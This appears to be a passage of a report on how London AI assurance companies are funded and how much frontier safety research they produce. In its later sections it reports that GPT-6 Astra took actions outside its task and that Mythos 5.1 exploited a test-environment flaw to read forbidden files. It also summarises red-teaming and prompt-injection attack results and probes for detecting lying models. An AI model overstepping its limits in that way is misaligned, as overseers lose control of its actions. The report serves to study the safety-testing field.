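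Most of the studies described here also recruited only in Britain or the United States; PRISM is the exception. As models improve, ordinary participants become less useful as a baseline. AISI's researchers had to find their champion debaters and professional canvassers outside Prolific.

### One pool for safety research and commercial products

Prolific's advertisement for an *AI Research Engineer* offers work on evaluation and alignment, but also describes human data as what distinguishes AI products from one another. Human comparisons of model responses can be used to train a model to refuse dangerous requests or to be more charming, and a developer may want both. Prolific does not appear to have published how much of its business comes from safety studies.

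Those safety studies also brought Prolific income, contrary to the funding view that its profits pay for such research. AISI supported the study of expert persuaders, so a public body paid for the participants. At about £12 an hour, their time in conversation alone would have cost roughly £50,000. Commercial customers may still help safety research indirectly, because their studies give people a reason to stay in the pool between academic studies.

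AISI has published the data behind its persuasion results but withholds most of the transcripts, partly because someone could use them to train more persuasive models. A company that wanted a better sales chatbot could try to collect similar conversations from the same participants.

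## Who funds these companies

The universities and public bodies that run safety studies on Prolific mostly pay for them from research budgets. A software company needs money before it has customers, because it has to build a product first. Many of the companies described so far got that money from venture capital funds, which buy shares in young companies and hope to sell the shares later for much more.

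### The main rounds, grants and contracts

Investors have put a little over £100 million into six of the companies: Mindgard, Geordie AI, Prolific, RevEng.AI, AI Score and Safe Intelligence. About £31 million of that went to Mindgard. Lancaster University announced in 2023 that IQ Capital and Lakestar had supplied Mindgard's first £3 million. Both invested again in August 2026, when Album VC led a $30 million round, according to the university.

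Geordie AI has raised $36.5 million in two rounds. Kahn (2026), in *Geordie AI raises $30 million Series A to be ‘air traffic control’*, puts its value after the second round at about $180 million. RevEng.AI raised $15 million in May 2026, in the same week as Geordie AI's second round and less than a year after its own first round of $4.15 million, as Page and Lunden (2026) reported in *RevEng.AI lands $15M to defend against the unintended risks of AI*. Tech.eu reports that AI Score raised $1 million in November 2025, before its larger round.

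Prolific raised £25 million from Partech and Oxford Science Enterprises, according to Bdaily's *London based AI training specialist strengthens US presence via £25m funding*. Safe Intelligence raised £4.15 million from three venture funds, Silverman reported.

| Company | Date | Amount | Who provided it | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mindgard | 2023 | £3 million | IQ Capital, Lakestar | Sell the platform to businesses |
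| Mindgard | 2024 | $8 million | Venture funds | Enter North America, speed up research and development |
| Mindgard | August 2026 | $30 million | Album VC (lead), Karma Ventures, four earlier investors | Product engineering, sales and marketing |
| Geordie AI | May 2026 | $30 million | Balderton Capital (lead), Crosspoint Capital, two earlier investors | Engineering and American sales teams |
| RevEng.AI | May 2026 | $15 million | NATO Innovation Fund (lead), In-Q-Tel, three venture funds | Expand the platform and operations |
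| AI Score | September 2026 | $5.4 million | Fuel Ventures (lead), GALLOS Technologies, individuals | Develop the platform and expand sales |
| Safe Intelligence | After 2021 | £4.15 million | Amadeus Capital Partners (lead), OTB Ventures, Vsquared Ventures | Bring the technology to industry |
| Trismik | Unconfirmed | £2 million (unconfirmed) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Prolific | July 2023 | £25 million | Partech, Oxford Science Enterprises | AI products and American growth |
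| Holistic AI | March 2024 | Not public | Mozilla Ventures | Growth |
| Holistic AI | 2024 | About £1.12 million (project value) | UK Research and Innovation | A risk platform for insurers |
| Leap Labs | April 2023 | $195,000 | Donors concerned about AI risk | Start an interpretability research organisation |
| Advai | From 2020 | Total unconfirmed | DASA and Dstl | New attacks on and defences for military AI |

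Some company-data websites list Holistic AI as having raised $200 million or $300 million. Neither the company nor any investor appears to have confirmed these figures, so its total funding is not public. Mozilla Ventures (2024) announced its investment without giving an amount. That fund began in 2022 with $35 million for all its investments, so the amount was probably modest. A $200 million round would be more than six times as large as the largest round in the table.

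Among the investments with a known purpose, only Mindgard's 2024 round was meant partly for research. Several others went partly to engineering, which might include some research, since the term covers both connecting a product to a customer's email system and inventing a way to detect an agent's hidden aim. The companies do not appear to have published a more detailed breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the £100 million paid for new methods and how much paid for salespeople.

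### Why venture capital needs fast growth

A company does not have to repay a venture fund, but the fund has to repay its own investors, usually within about ten years. Most start-ups fail or stay small, so a few successes have to make up for the rest.

Suppose a fund puts £5 million into each of 20 companies and wants to turn the £100 million into £300 million. Ten of the companies fail, and seven return only the £35 million invested in them. The other three have to return £265 million, almost 18 times the £15 million invested in them. Such a fund would rather back a company with a one-in-ten chance of returning 30 times the investment, or three times on average, than one that is certain to double it. By this standard, a testing company that grows slowly is a poor investment even if its research is excellent.

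At Geordie AI's value of $180 million, $30 million buys a sixth of the company. For that stake to grow tenfold, the company has to be worth $1.8 billion, or more if it issues new shares along the way. If buyers value it at ten times its annual sales, it needs sales of $180 million a year. If customers paid an average of $200,000 a year, an invented figure, that would take 900 customers. Kahn reports that Geordie AI now works in roughly 30 customer environments.

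This arithmetic supports Hobbhahn's account of how companies drift away from frontier models. If there are ten frontier developers, each would have to pay $18 million a year to produce the same sales. The largest could afford it, but a start-up can't count on all ten buying, and many of the developers have their own safety teams. Selling to ordinary businesses is a much easier way to reach the target.

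Investors also want the growth soon. Geordie AI had 37 staff in May 2026 and expected to have about 50 within three months. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, including office space and computing, $30 million would last about two and a half years without sales revenue. The company would need to show results before then to raise its next round on good terms, so it would be hard to fit in a research project that might work in five years.

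Competition might still give a company a reason to do research. Henry Comfort, Geordie AI's chief executive, told Kahn that the main threat is large software companies selling rival products to their existing customers. Microsoft, ServiceNow and OpenAI already offer tools for supervising agents. A start-up can't match their sales networks, so it needs a better product or an advantage they lack, such as independence from the companies that sell the agents. New methods could improve the product, and venture capital can pay for them years before customers would.

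Investors can therefore finance research, as the funding view holds, but they have reason to finance the kind that helps a product sell. When they explain their investments publicly, they mostly cite ordinary business problems. Manjari Chandran-Ramesh of Amadeus Capital Partners, which led Safe Intelligence's round, told Silverman that banks and insurers were keeping AI out of customer-facing and regulated work because they feared it was not robust enough. In this account, customers pay for testing so that they can use more AI, which is consistent with the reliability view.

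Geordie AI's best sales story is that its software found Owkin, a biotech company, running three times as many agents as Owkin had realised. Geordie AI says a trial also let Owkin reduce its exposure to risk by $12 million to $13 million, calculated by Owkin's own method. Investors can easily imagine other companies paying to avoid such losses. Nobody can yet put a similar figure on the benefit of detecting a scheming model, and most of that benefit would go to people who are not customers.

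### Investors who want something besides profit

RevEng.AI's main investors have a strategic interest in its product. The NATO Innovation Fund, which is backed by NATO members, led the round. In-Q-Tel, which invests for the CIA and other American agencies, also invested in the company. David Ordonez of the NATO fund told Page and Lunden that specialists can inspect only a handful of compiled programs a day, at thousands of dollars each. He wants governments to be able to check large numbers of these programs.

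These investors can also help with sales. James Patrick-Evans, RevEng.AI's founder, said the NATO fund's backing gives the company access to government, defence and infrastructure organisations. That access could be as valuable to a small company as the money. The backing also steers RevEng.AI towards customers who keep their findings secret, and the company has not disclosed which organisations use its software. AI Score has similar connections, since its investors included people from national security.

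Mozilla Ventures describes itself as an impact fund, meaning it wants its investments to improve the internet and the technology industry as well as make money. That might make it more patient than an ordinary fund if Holistic AI wanted to spend money on public research. But Mozilla Ventures presented the company mainly as a way for businesses to adopt AI at scale, with transparency and safety as its principles. An investor that wants safer AI may be thinking more about bias in hiring than about loss of control over a frontier model.

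### What a government contract pays for

A contract obliges a company to deliver something specific by a certain date, so a government that wants a new test can order one. Investors can only hope that a company's research will lead to sales.

Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement website, lists a contract worth £545,000 that ran from December 2024 to September 2025. The supplier had to design and build "capture the flag" tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber-attacks. The model tries to break into a computer set up for the test and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. The score depends on whether it finds the flag, not on a judge's opinion. The contract's subject and Whitehall address suggest that the buyer was AISI, then part of DSIT.

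This kind of purchase could fund frontier safety research if the tests are new and public, because they measure a dangerous ability in capable models. But a government has reason to keep some tests private, since a developer could raise a model's score by training it on published tests without changing its real ability.

Defence contracts often have more to do with deploying AI than with assuring it. The £2.5 million competition in the AI Model Arena, for example, is for suppliers of vision models, not for Advai. Advai's income from defence is unconfirmed. At list price, three one-year licences for its testing service would bring in about as much as the total value of Holistic AI's insurance project.

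Small companies also compete for a limited share of the defence budget. The ten largest suppliers account for 39% of the MOD's procurement spending, according to *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, by the American think tank CSIS. Much of Britain's AI talent works in smaller firms that serve civilian customers. A testing company might have to work as a subcontractor to one of the ten largest suppliers, on whatever part of a project that supplier hands over.

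### Grants that pay for products

Holistic AI received public money in two stages, according to Innovate UK's *Holistic AI* (2026). An initial grant paid for a feasibility study of its platform for insurers, which helped the company bring together partners and check that insurers wanted the product. A second project, worth about £1.12 million, turned the idea into something the company could deploy.

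UKRI's *£19 million to accelerate trustworthy and responsible AI* lists the second project among the scheme's 21 winners. UKRI (UK Research and Innovation) is the country's main public research funder, but this scheme's stated aim was to speed up the adoption of trustworthy AI. The other winners included an explainable assistant for interior designers, tools for monitoring medical AI and a system for managing buildings. Holistic AI's project title described its platform as "first-to-market".

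A grant from a research funder therefore doesn't necessarily pay for frontier safety research, or even for research in the academic sense. Holistic AI may well have needed new methods to quantify the risk of an AI system, which could be useful to others. But the project's success depended on whether insurers could use the platform, and a published paper would have been a by-product.

Company grants also tend to cover only part of a project's cost. In one recent competition, described in Innovate UK's *AI Champions*, small and medium-sized businesses could apply for up to 70% of the cost of a feasibility study. A company with a £250,000 study would get at most £175,000 and have to find the rest from sales or investors. It is more likely to find that money if the study might lead to a product. The competition is for "frontier AI", meaning state-of-the-art technology, and does not require the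 work to concern safety.

Mindgard had public support before it had investors. According to Lancaster University, this included support from Innovate UK and two programmes that help universities put their research to use. In 2023 the company also completed a government-funded course for academics starting cyber security businesses. Public money, including grants to Garraghan's laboratory, therefore paid for much of the early research and part of the effort to turn it into a company. Venture capital then paid for the expansion, as is common for university spin-outs.

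### Leap Labs and the donors who hoped for a business

Leap Labs is the only company in the table with a confirmed grant from donors who specialise in AI risk. On 14 April 2023 Jessica Rumbelow received $195,000 to start an interpretability research organisation, according to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Jessica Rumbelow*. The fund's team made the grant through the Long-Term Future Fund, a charity fund for reducing risks to humanity's future.

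The proposal was a small example of the funding view, since sales of commercial applications were meant to sustain long-term research. On this reasoning, a grant can lead to more research than it pays for directly. If the $195,000 had led to a business that spent $500,000 a year on public safety research for five years, each dollar donated would have produced almost $13 of research.

The donors also took the risk that the business would change its aims. A grant like this normally gives the donor no shares or vote, and so little influence once the money is spent. Leap Labs's move into scientific discovery reduced the value of the grant for a donor who wanted safer AI, even if the new business does well. An investor might welcome a move into a bigger market. The fund's own record of the outcome ends with the founding of the company.

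Donors could reduce this risk by paying for specific research instead of a company's first year. They would then give up the chance that their money might be multiplied, because a business that never starts can't fund anything. The choice depends on how often safety companies keep their original aims, and one case is little evidence of that.

### The AI Assurance Innovation Fund

The British government designed its £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund to support new methods for dealing with the risks of highly capable AI, which is almost exactly the work that venture capitalists neglect. The fund could pay for research and prototypes as well as trials.

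The first round may not have opened in spring 2026 as planned. *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, still described the funding in the future tense when an analyst updated it on 28 July, and it named no winners. By early December the government did not appear to have announced an opening or any awards. The break-up of DSIT in July may have caused some of the delay, but it came after the planned opening.

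A late grant can be almost as bad for a small company as no grant. If a start-up planned to hire two researchers in June with the fund's help, it has since had to pay them some other way, put them on customers' projects or do without them. The whole fund is also only about a third of what Mindgard alone has raised.

The UK government wanted to explore using some of the fund to test assurance methods in its AI Adoption Hubs, which encourage businesses to use AI. The fund might therefore have supported work closer to commercial use than its purpose suggests. The trials could help a company show that its method works outside a laboratory. They would also favour methods for the AI that businesses are adopting now.

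### Sovereign AI

Sovereign AI is a larger government programme to help British AI companies start and grow in the UK. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, called it the government's "bet on Britain", according to Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund*.

The UK government's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme* lists "AI Trust Integrity and Assurance" as one of its six focus areas. The grants pay to create an asset, such as equipment or something intangible, and to get it working, but not for ordinary running costs. A testing company might therefore get a grant to build a large shared collection of attacks on AI agents, but not to employ staff to run those attacks for customers. The collection could help many researchers if the company had to let them use it.

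The programme's procurement scheme makes the government an early customer. It began on 31 August 2026 with four competitions and £100 million (HM Treasury, *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, 2026). One, run with the National Cyber Security Centre, was for testing the security and resilience of AI agents. The others concerned the health service, computing efficiency, and connecting AI to defence systems.

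The agent competition suits several of the companies here. Mindgard attacks agents, Geordie AI tracks what agents can access, and Advai already works with the government on tests. The scheme also removes two obstacles small suppliers often complain about. It can pay part of the funding in advance, and companies keep the intellectual property they create, so they can sell the result to other customers.

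Keeping the property rights makes a contract more attractive to investors, but it also lets a company keep its method secret. If a government pays for a new agent test and leaves the rights with the supplier, it helps create a product, but others can use the research only if the supplier publishes it. The scheme is also meant for technology past early research, which rules out most work on basic questions, such as how to tell whether a model is hiding its aims.

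The scheme had grown to £180 million by December. On 2 December the government named the scheme's first two winners in the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). Arondite won £3.1 million for software that lets the armed forces swap one AI model for another without replacing the systems around it. Doubleword won £2 million to run openly available models on British computers and halve the cost of their output.

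Neither Doubleword nor Arondite, the first companies to win contracts under the £180m Sovereign AI scheme, sells AI assurance. Their two awards total less than 3% of the scheme's budget, so plenty remains for the agent competition, for which the government had not yet announced a winner. A second round is due to open on 7 December (Wraight, 2026, *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme*).

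Arondite's contract could indirectly create demand for applied testing. If the military can change models easily, it has to know whether each new one is good enough, and the AI Model Arena is built to assess that.

### Money given directly for alignment research

The Alignment Project, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) runs, funds alignment research. It began in July 2025 with £15 million and grew to £27 million for 60 projects, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That is an average of £450,000 per project. There were more than 800 applications, so at most about one in 13 succeeded.

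The Alignment Project's funding conditions are very different from those of a venture fund, which would want to know about sales figures. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* requires applicants to show that their research bears on alignment or control and goes beyond small improvements to existing work, and to explain how others will learn of the findings. These conditions come close to the definition of frontier safety research. Successful applicants report on agreed milestones and submit a final report.

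For-profit companies could apply, subject to extra terms, so the rules did not exclude Mindgard or Advai. But the project normally pays monthly in arrears. A start-up that spends £40,000 a month on a research team has to cover the first month itself, and later months too if a report is late. Universities can cover such costs more easily. The project also offers winners access to private investment for research that might become a product. Ralston's Safe AI Fund is one of the project's backers.

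None of the London companies is confirmed to have won a grant from the project, and the three winners that AISI chose as examples are not assurance companies. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one part proposes explanations and another checks them. Economists led from Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Two Stanford researchers want to make the results of training easier to predict.

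AI developers supply some of the money. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also backers. Here frontier developers fund outside safety research as donors, so they don't get a report on their own product, and the researchers don't have to persuade them to renew a contract.

The £27 million is large for this field. Open Philanthropy, the biggest charitable funder of AI safety, gave around $12 million to technical work on alignment and oversight in the year before the project began, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Open Philanthropy is the main funder of Transformer, a news publication.

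The London companies have raised about four times as much from investors as the Alignment Project has in funding. They would have matched the project if they had spent a quarter of that money on frontier safety research, but their stated plans for engineering and sales make that very unlikely. The total a company raises is therefore a bad guide to how much it contributes to such research, and £1 million given for a specific piece of alignment research may produce more of it than £10 million invested in a security company.

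Companies have had less access to AISI's other grants. *Strengthening AI resilience* lists 20 projects that AISI gave up to £200,000 each in 2025 to study the risks of using AI in critical infrastructure and other important systems. Universities led most of the projects. A few companies took part, including Newton's Tree, which works on AI in hospitals and had also won money from UKRI's £19 million scheme. None of the companies in the table above is on the list.

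The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund invites only academic and non-profit applicants, according to the institute's *Grants*. This excludes Mindgard, though Garraghan's laboratory at Lancaster could apply. The fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 for research that addresses unsolved problems in AI security and would not happen without the grant.

When the AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project's winners, it expected to open another round in summer 2026. It later closed applications and said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely that year, but it expects to run more grant programmes for academics.

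## How much of the companies' research concerns frontier models

A company's published work is better evidence of what it did than its funding announcements, which describe how it planned to use the money. System cards are also useful, because frontier developers often use them to name the outsiders who tested a model before its release.

### What the companies have published

The table gives examples of technical work that six of the companies have released since 2023. It gives no totals because they would depend heavily on whose papers they included. Mindgard's total would be much higher if it included everything from Garraghan's laboratory at Lancaster than if it included only papers by the company's employees. Similarly, Prolific's customers publish many more studies than its staff do.

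| Company | Main subjects | Two examples | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advai | Robustness of vision models | Case study on object detection; tests for the AI Model Arena | Applied testing and security |
| Mindgard | Guardrails, model theft | *kNNGuard*; the study that evaded six guardrails | Applied testing and security |
| Leap Labs | Explaining models, finding patterns in data | PIZZA; *The Discovery Engine* | Mostly general science |
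| Holistic AI | Bias | Open-source bias library; paper on New York's measure | Applied testing, compliance |
| Prolific | Human preferences, survey quality | HUMAINE; the reply to Westwood | Mostly social science |
| Safe Intelligence | Verification, testing of agents | H²V; Spec27 | Applied testing and security |

None of the twelve examples is frontier safety research. Several are new, and other people can use many of them, but they deal with topics such as vehicles in fog, leaked data and unfair hiring. Two companies don't fit the three classes well, because helping scientists analyse data and asking people which chatbot they prefer are neither assurance nor safety research.

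The companies may do more work on frontier models than the table suggests, because some of their work is not public. The details of Advai's adversarial patterns are secret for defence reasons, and Mindgard reports most of what it finds for its customers confidentially. Advai also does not appear to have published any findings from its work with the Frontier AI Taskforce.

Including older papers can overstate how much of the companies' research concerns frontier models. Rumbelow's work on glitch tokens concerned some of the leading language models of the time, but she did it before she had the money to start Leap Labs. Counting it as the company's research would credit the market with work that no customer or investor paid for.

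### A shared paper on interpretability

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is the closest link between the six companies and research on frontier models. It reviews what researchers still need to solve before they can explain how neural networks work inside. Its 29 authors include Rumbelow and staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Mechanistic interpretability researchers look for the general methods a model has learned, whereas a tool like PIZZA explains one answer at a time. To understand a model by Sharkey and colleagues' demanding standard, researchers must be able to use what they know about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on unfamiliar inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

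One approach is to work backwards from the finished model in three steps. To find out why a model refuses to give instructions for making explosives, researchers would first split the network into simpler parts. They would then form a hypothesis about what a part does, perhaps that it recognises dangerous chemicals. Finally, they would test the hypothesis, for example by switching the part off and checking whether the refusals stop.

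The last step raises the same problem Leap Labs had with its first product, because nobody has a correct explanation to compare with. One remedy is to practise on "model organisms", which are models that make hypotheses easier to check. For example, if someone has trained a model to hide a particular fact, a good method should find that fact.

Sharkey and colleagues list five goals for interpretability. The first is to monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous thinking, and the last is to extract knowledge from them to learn about the world. Leap Labs pursues the last goal with its current product. Its move into science therefore kept it within a recognised branch of interpretability, but took it away from the one that matters most for frontier safety.

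The paper is close to frontier safety research, since anyone can use its list of problems and several of them concern the control of advanced models. But it is weak evidence about the market. Leap Labs has one of the 29 names on the paper, which does not show how much time the company spent on it, and another London company, Apollo Research, compiled it on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder.

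### Who tests frontier models before release

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) covers two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself but also credits outsiders.

| Outside organisation | What it did | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| METR, an AI safety research group | Assessed the model's ability to do AI research | Probably unable to automate frontier projects lasting several weeks |
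| Trajectory Labs | Spent about 74 hours and 6,500 requests trying to get help with cyber-attacks | No complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | Sent over 6,700 hostile prompts | No output that attackers could turn into a weapon |
| Gray Swan | Ran an automated attacker against the safeguards | Useful answers to 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use questions |
| SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science | Helped to develop two long virology tests | Mythos 5.1 scored above Anthropic's level of concern on both |

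None of the six London companies is among the outsiders that Anthropic credits for its tests of biology, cyber-attacks, AI research and prompt injection. Prolific could still have been involved, because Anthropic uses "data work platforms", which it does not name in the card, to find people who compare answers and try to make its models misbehave.

The newest card, from November, again includes a report by METR (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). In July, Anthropic used AISI to test how well Claude Opus 5 could attack a practice computer network.

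OpenAI also uses both public bodies and companies to test its models. AISI and Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. AISI found that the model sometimes took actions outside its task, including simulated attacks on software suppliers, even when its instructions clearly stated the limits.

Irregular, a security company that works mainly with AI developers and governments, also tested Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in every simulated network attack, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 94%. The success rate for finding and exploiting software flaws rose from 85% to 100%, but Astra did not defeat fully hardened targets. OpenAI had already cited Irregular's evaluations in its system cards for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

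OpenAI hired ControlPlane, a security consultancy that appears to be based in London. The company's case study, *OpenAI*, describes its red-teaming of GPT-4o, o3-mini and two agents, Operator and deep research. An ordinary security firm can therefore win work on frontier models even if it was not founded to make them safe.

Google gives less detail about outside assessors. When it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said that AISI had received early access and that companies including Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode had assessed the model.

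A system card can also leave testers out. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that results from its red-teaming period were under non-disclosure agreements or needed its approval before publication. It agreed on excerpts with the testers but had the final say on what went into the card. A London company could therefore have tested a frontier model without any public record of it.

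Even so, the cards show that there are buyers who pay for frontier testing, which contradicts a simple version of the drift view, that companies leave this work because there is no money in it. Anthropic describes several of its testers as contracted, and it hires more than one for the same kind of work. The difficulty for a London company is that there are few buyers and they already have suppliers.

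### Gray Swan's route into the frontier labs

Like Mindgard, Pittsburgh-based Gray Swan grew out of university research on attacking AI, sells red-teaming and run-time protection, and raised a large round in 2026. It raised $40 million in May, according to *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), an announcement made on the company's behalf.

Link also wrote that 11 recent system cards cited Gray Swan. *Defining The Frontier of AI Security*, published by Madrona, which co-led the round, attributes the 11 to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Neither source lists the cards, so the exact number is hard to check.

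The cards confirm the pattern. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on a Gray Swan test, and it used Gray Swan's tests again in September. Both cards came out after the count of 11, so the total has probably risen. Madrona said Gray Swan was the only outside security partner in the card for an earlier Mythos model, but Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs also appear in the latest cards.

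Frontier developers help pay for Gray Swan's public research through its Arena, a website where people compete to make AI models break their rules. *Gray Swan revamps red-teaming contest for AI agents* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up $300,000 in prizes for a prompt-injection contest that began in October 2026.

After a contest ends, Gray Swan uses the attacks to train its automated attacker, Shade, and its protective software, and sells both to businesses. It has also worked with AI developers, AISI and AISI's American counterpart to turn attacks from earlier contests into a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing models fairly. The current version has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios.

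Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with both the benchmark and Shade. The large difference between the results shows why a developer might want an outside attacker that adapts.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts | Successful at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | 0.1% | 1.0% chance within 15 attempts |
| Shade, coding tasks | 9.26% | 31 of 40 scenarios within 200 attempts |
| Shade, coding tasks, with extra protection | 2.05% | 18 of 40 scenarios within 200 attempts |

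The tests use different scenarios, so adaptation does not explain the whole gap. Shade had also practised on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, an advantage that real attackers usually lack. Its average success rate of 9.26% is also misleading, because some scenarios must be far harder to attack than others. If every attempt had that chance of success, the chance of 200 failures in a row would be less than one in 200 million, yet every attempt failed in nine scenarios.

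Gray Swan is the best evidence for the funding view among the companies discussed here. Developers pay it to attack their newest models, it builds a product from those attacks, and outsiders get a test they can use to compare models. Gray Swan says it has more than 20 customers, including ordinary businesses, so it has not had to choose between selling to them and selling to developers.

The harms in the benchmark are mostly data theft, damage to systems and unwanted payments, so much of the work is applied security. However, an agent that resists hijacking is also harder to use for catastrophic harm. Gray Swan also runs private contests, some on models without safeguards, and participants sign non-disclosure agreements.

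Its founders had also studied such attacks for over a decade before they had customers, which gave them a reputation that few start-ups can match. One of them, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Mindgard may have equally good methods and still struggle to get the same meetings.

### Conjecture and Faculty

Conjecture was one London attempt to combine frontier safety work with a business. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it in 2022 as a for-profit alignment research company. They also planned to sell products, and raised money from technology investors before they had any to sell.

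In December 2022, Conjecture's Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted early results on sparse autoencoders, which translate a model's tangled internal activity into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Other researchers, including some at the frontier developer Anthropic, built on this investor-funded work and made sparse autoencoders one of the main tools for studying language models.

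But Conjecture had not funded this research from sales. It later released a transcription product and changed its research plan to building AI that reasons in steps people can follow. Sharkey and Braun went to Apollo Research, and Sharkey became the lead author of the 2025 paper on open problems. In December 2024 Conjecture published a plan for what it calls cognitive software, which it presented as a safer way to build AI. The company does not appear to have published figures showing that its products pay for its research.

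Conjecture's history is good evidence that investors will sometimes fund frontier safety research, but not that customers will later take over the cost. Its most widely circulated research came from its first year, when it had the least need to please customers.

Faculty, which is not one of the six companies, took almost the opposite route. It was already a well-established London consultancy building AI systems for businesses and public bodies when it added safety testing for AISI and AI developers. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic credits Faculty with helping to develop tests of a model's ability to analyse and redesign pathogens.

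Faculty could afford specialists because it had income from work other than frontier testing. This avoids the pressure Hobbhahn described, but it also makes frontier testing a small part of the business that Faculty can drop without much loss.

Accenture, a far larger consultancy, reportedly bought Faculty in 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri still named Faculty in November among the firms in the British testing industry around AISI. The purchase shows that a company that tests frontier models can become valuable, but Faculty's value probably came much more from its ordinary AI work. Faculty also ran its tests as a service to clients, who decided what to publish. Its sales funded frontier testing, but only sometimes funded research that others could build on.

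### What a tester can learn with more access

Some safety questions are out of reach for anyone who can only send a model messages.

| What the tester gets | What the tester can study |
|---|---|
| The released product | Whether attacks work on the version customers use |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether it mentions that it may be in a test |
| An early version without safeguards | What it could do for somebody who got past them |
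| Its weights and activations | Whether its internal activity changes when it lies |
| Versions saved during training | When a bad habit first appeared |

Access to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can matter for detecting scheming, because a scheming model's answers may look just like a safe model's. A researcher who can read the model's activations can try training a probe, a simple classifier, on cases in which the model is known to be lying or telling the truth, and then running it while the model answers new questions.

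Probes can also mislead because they detect correlations, as Sharkey and colleagues point out. If the lies in the training examples are all longer than the truths, the probe may learn to recognise length instead of lying. To check for this, the researcher has to change the suspected signal inside the model and see whether the model's behaviour changes, which again requires access to the weights.

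Developers rarely give outsiders as much access as Anthropic gave METR for its September assessment of Mythos 5.1. METR had ten working days with the model and could see its written reasoning. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview one of its researchers. METR based its conclusions mainly on this information, supplemented by its own tests. A small vendor with equally good tests might have no way to get the same information.

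Access may be getting tighter. Anthropic now requires outside evaluations to run with its blocking software switched on. In Gray Swan's benchmark, that software redirected about 23% of Fable 5.1's runs, and roughly half of its runs involving code, to an older model. These conditions are realistic because customers experience the same thing, but a tester may be studying two models at once.

Anthropic has reasons to be careful. During outside testing, a partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment and read files it was not meant to access. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity, but it suggests that companies testing such models need to pay for secure computers and staff to monitor the tests, which is harder for a start-up than for a government institute.

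Even AISI doesn't get everything it needs. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), it could not properly test the final safeguards on GPT-5.5, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word that they worked. In September 2026 the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI got its access back after 17 days. A company whose product depended on such access could have lost more than two weeks of work.

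### Useful work without special access

A small company can still study open-weight models, which anyone can download. The work on glitch tokens began with one of these, GPT-2, and Ronchetti's audit of *kNNGuard* needed only small open models.

Good testing software is also free. AISI released Inspect, its framework for building and running tests, as open source. A tester specifies the tasks, how the model should attempt them and how to score the results. Another team can then run the same test on a different model. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that wider use would lower costs for new firms, and that British firms would benefit most because they are close to the people who improve it.

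Research on open models has limits. An open model may lack the ability that makes a closed one dangerous, and a tester can't use it to check whether a particular company's safeguards work. Sharkey and colleagues also treat studying a wider range of models as an open problem, because a mechanism found in one may not exist in another. But open models are good enough for much of the work on probes, backdoors and monitoring, and researchers can study them without anyone's permission.

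Lack of access explains why the six companies seldom test unreleased models, but it explains the rest of their output less well. Open language models were already available when Leap Labs built an interpretability engine that supported only image classifiers. A shortage of paying customers more likely explains why so few of these companies have published research on frontier models.

### Which results others have used

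In 2024 Sander Land and Max Bartolo of the AI company Cohere built on the discovery of glitch tokens by publishing an automatic way to find tokens that a model has hardly seen in training. They found such tokens in many models, and developers can use the method to clean up a model's vocabulary. But the original discovery dates from Rumbelow's time as a trainee researcher.

Mindgard's flaw reports have led at least one software maker, Zed, to change its product. This benefits users and is a typical result of security research. Advai's tests have changed how the Ministry of Defence compares suppliers' vision models. There appear to be no public figures on frontier developers' use of Holistic AI's bias library, and no public examples of them using Safe Intelligence's verification methods.

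Of the six companies, Prolific has had the clearest effect on frontier research, more through its service than its papers. AISI's persuasion experiments and Shi and colleagues' study of oversight both used participants from Prolific.

Frontier testers have adopted a method from Irregular, a company not based in London. Its SOLVE framework scores how difficult a cyber-security challenge is, so that testers can judge what a model's success means. According to SiliconANGLE, the British government uses it, and Anthropic used it to assess the cyber risks of Claude 4.

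## Whether paid assurance can be trusted

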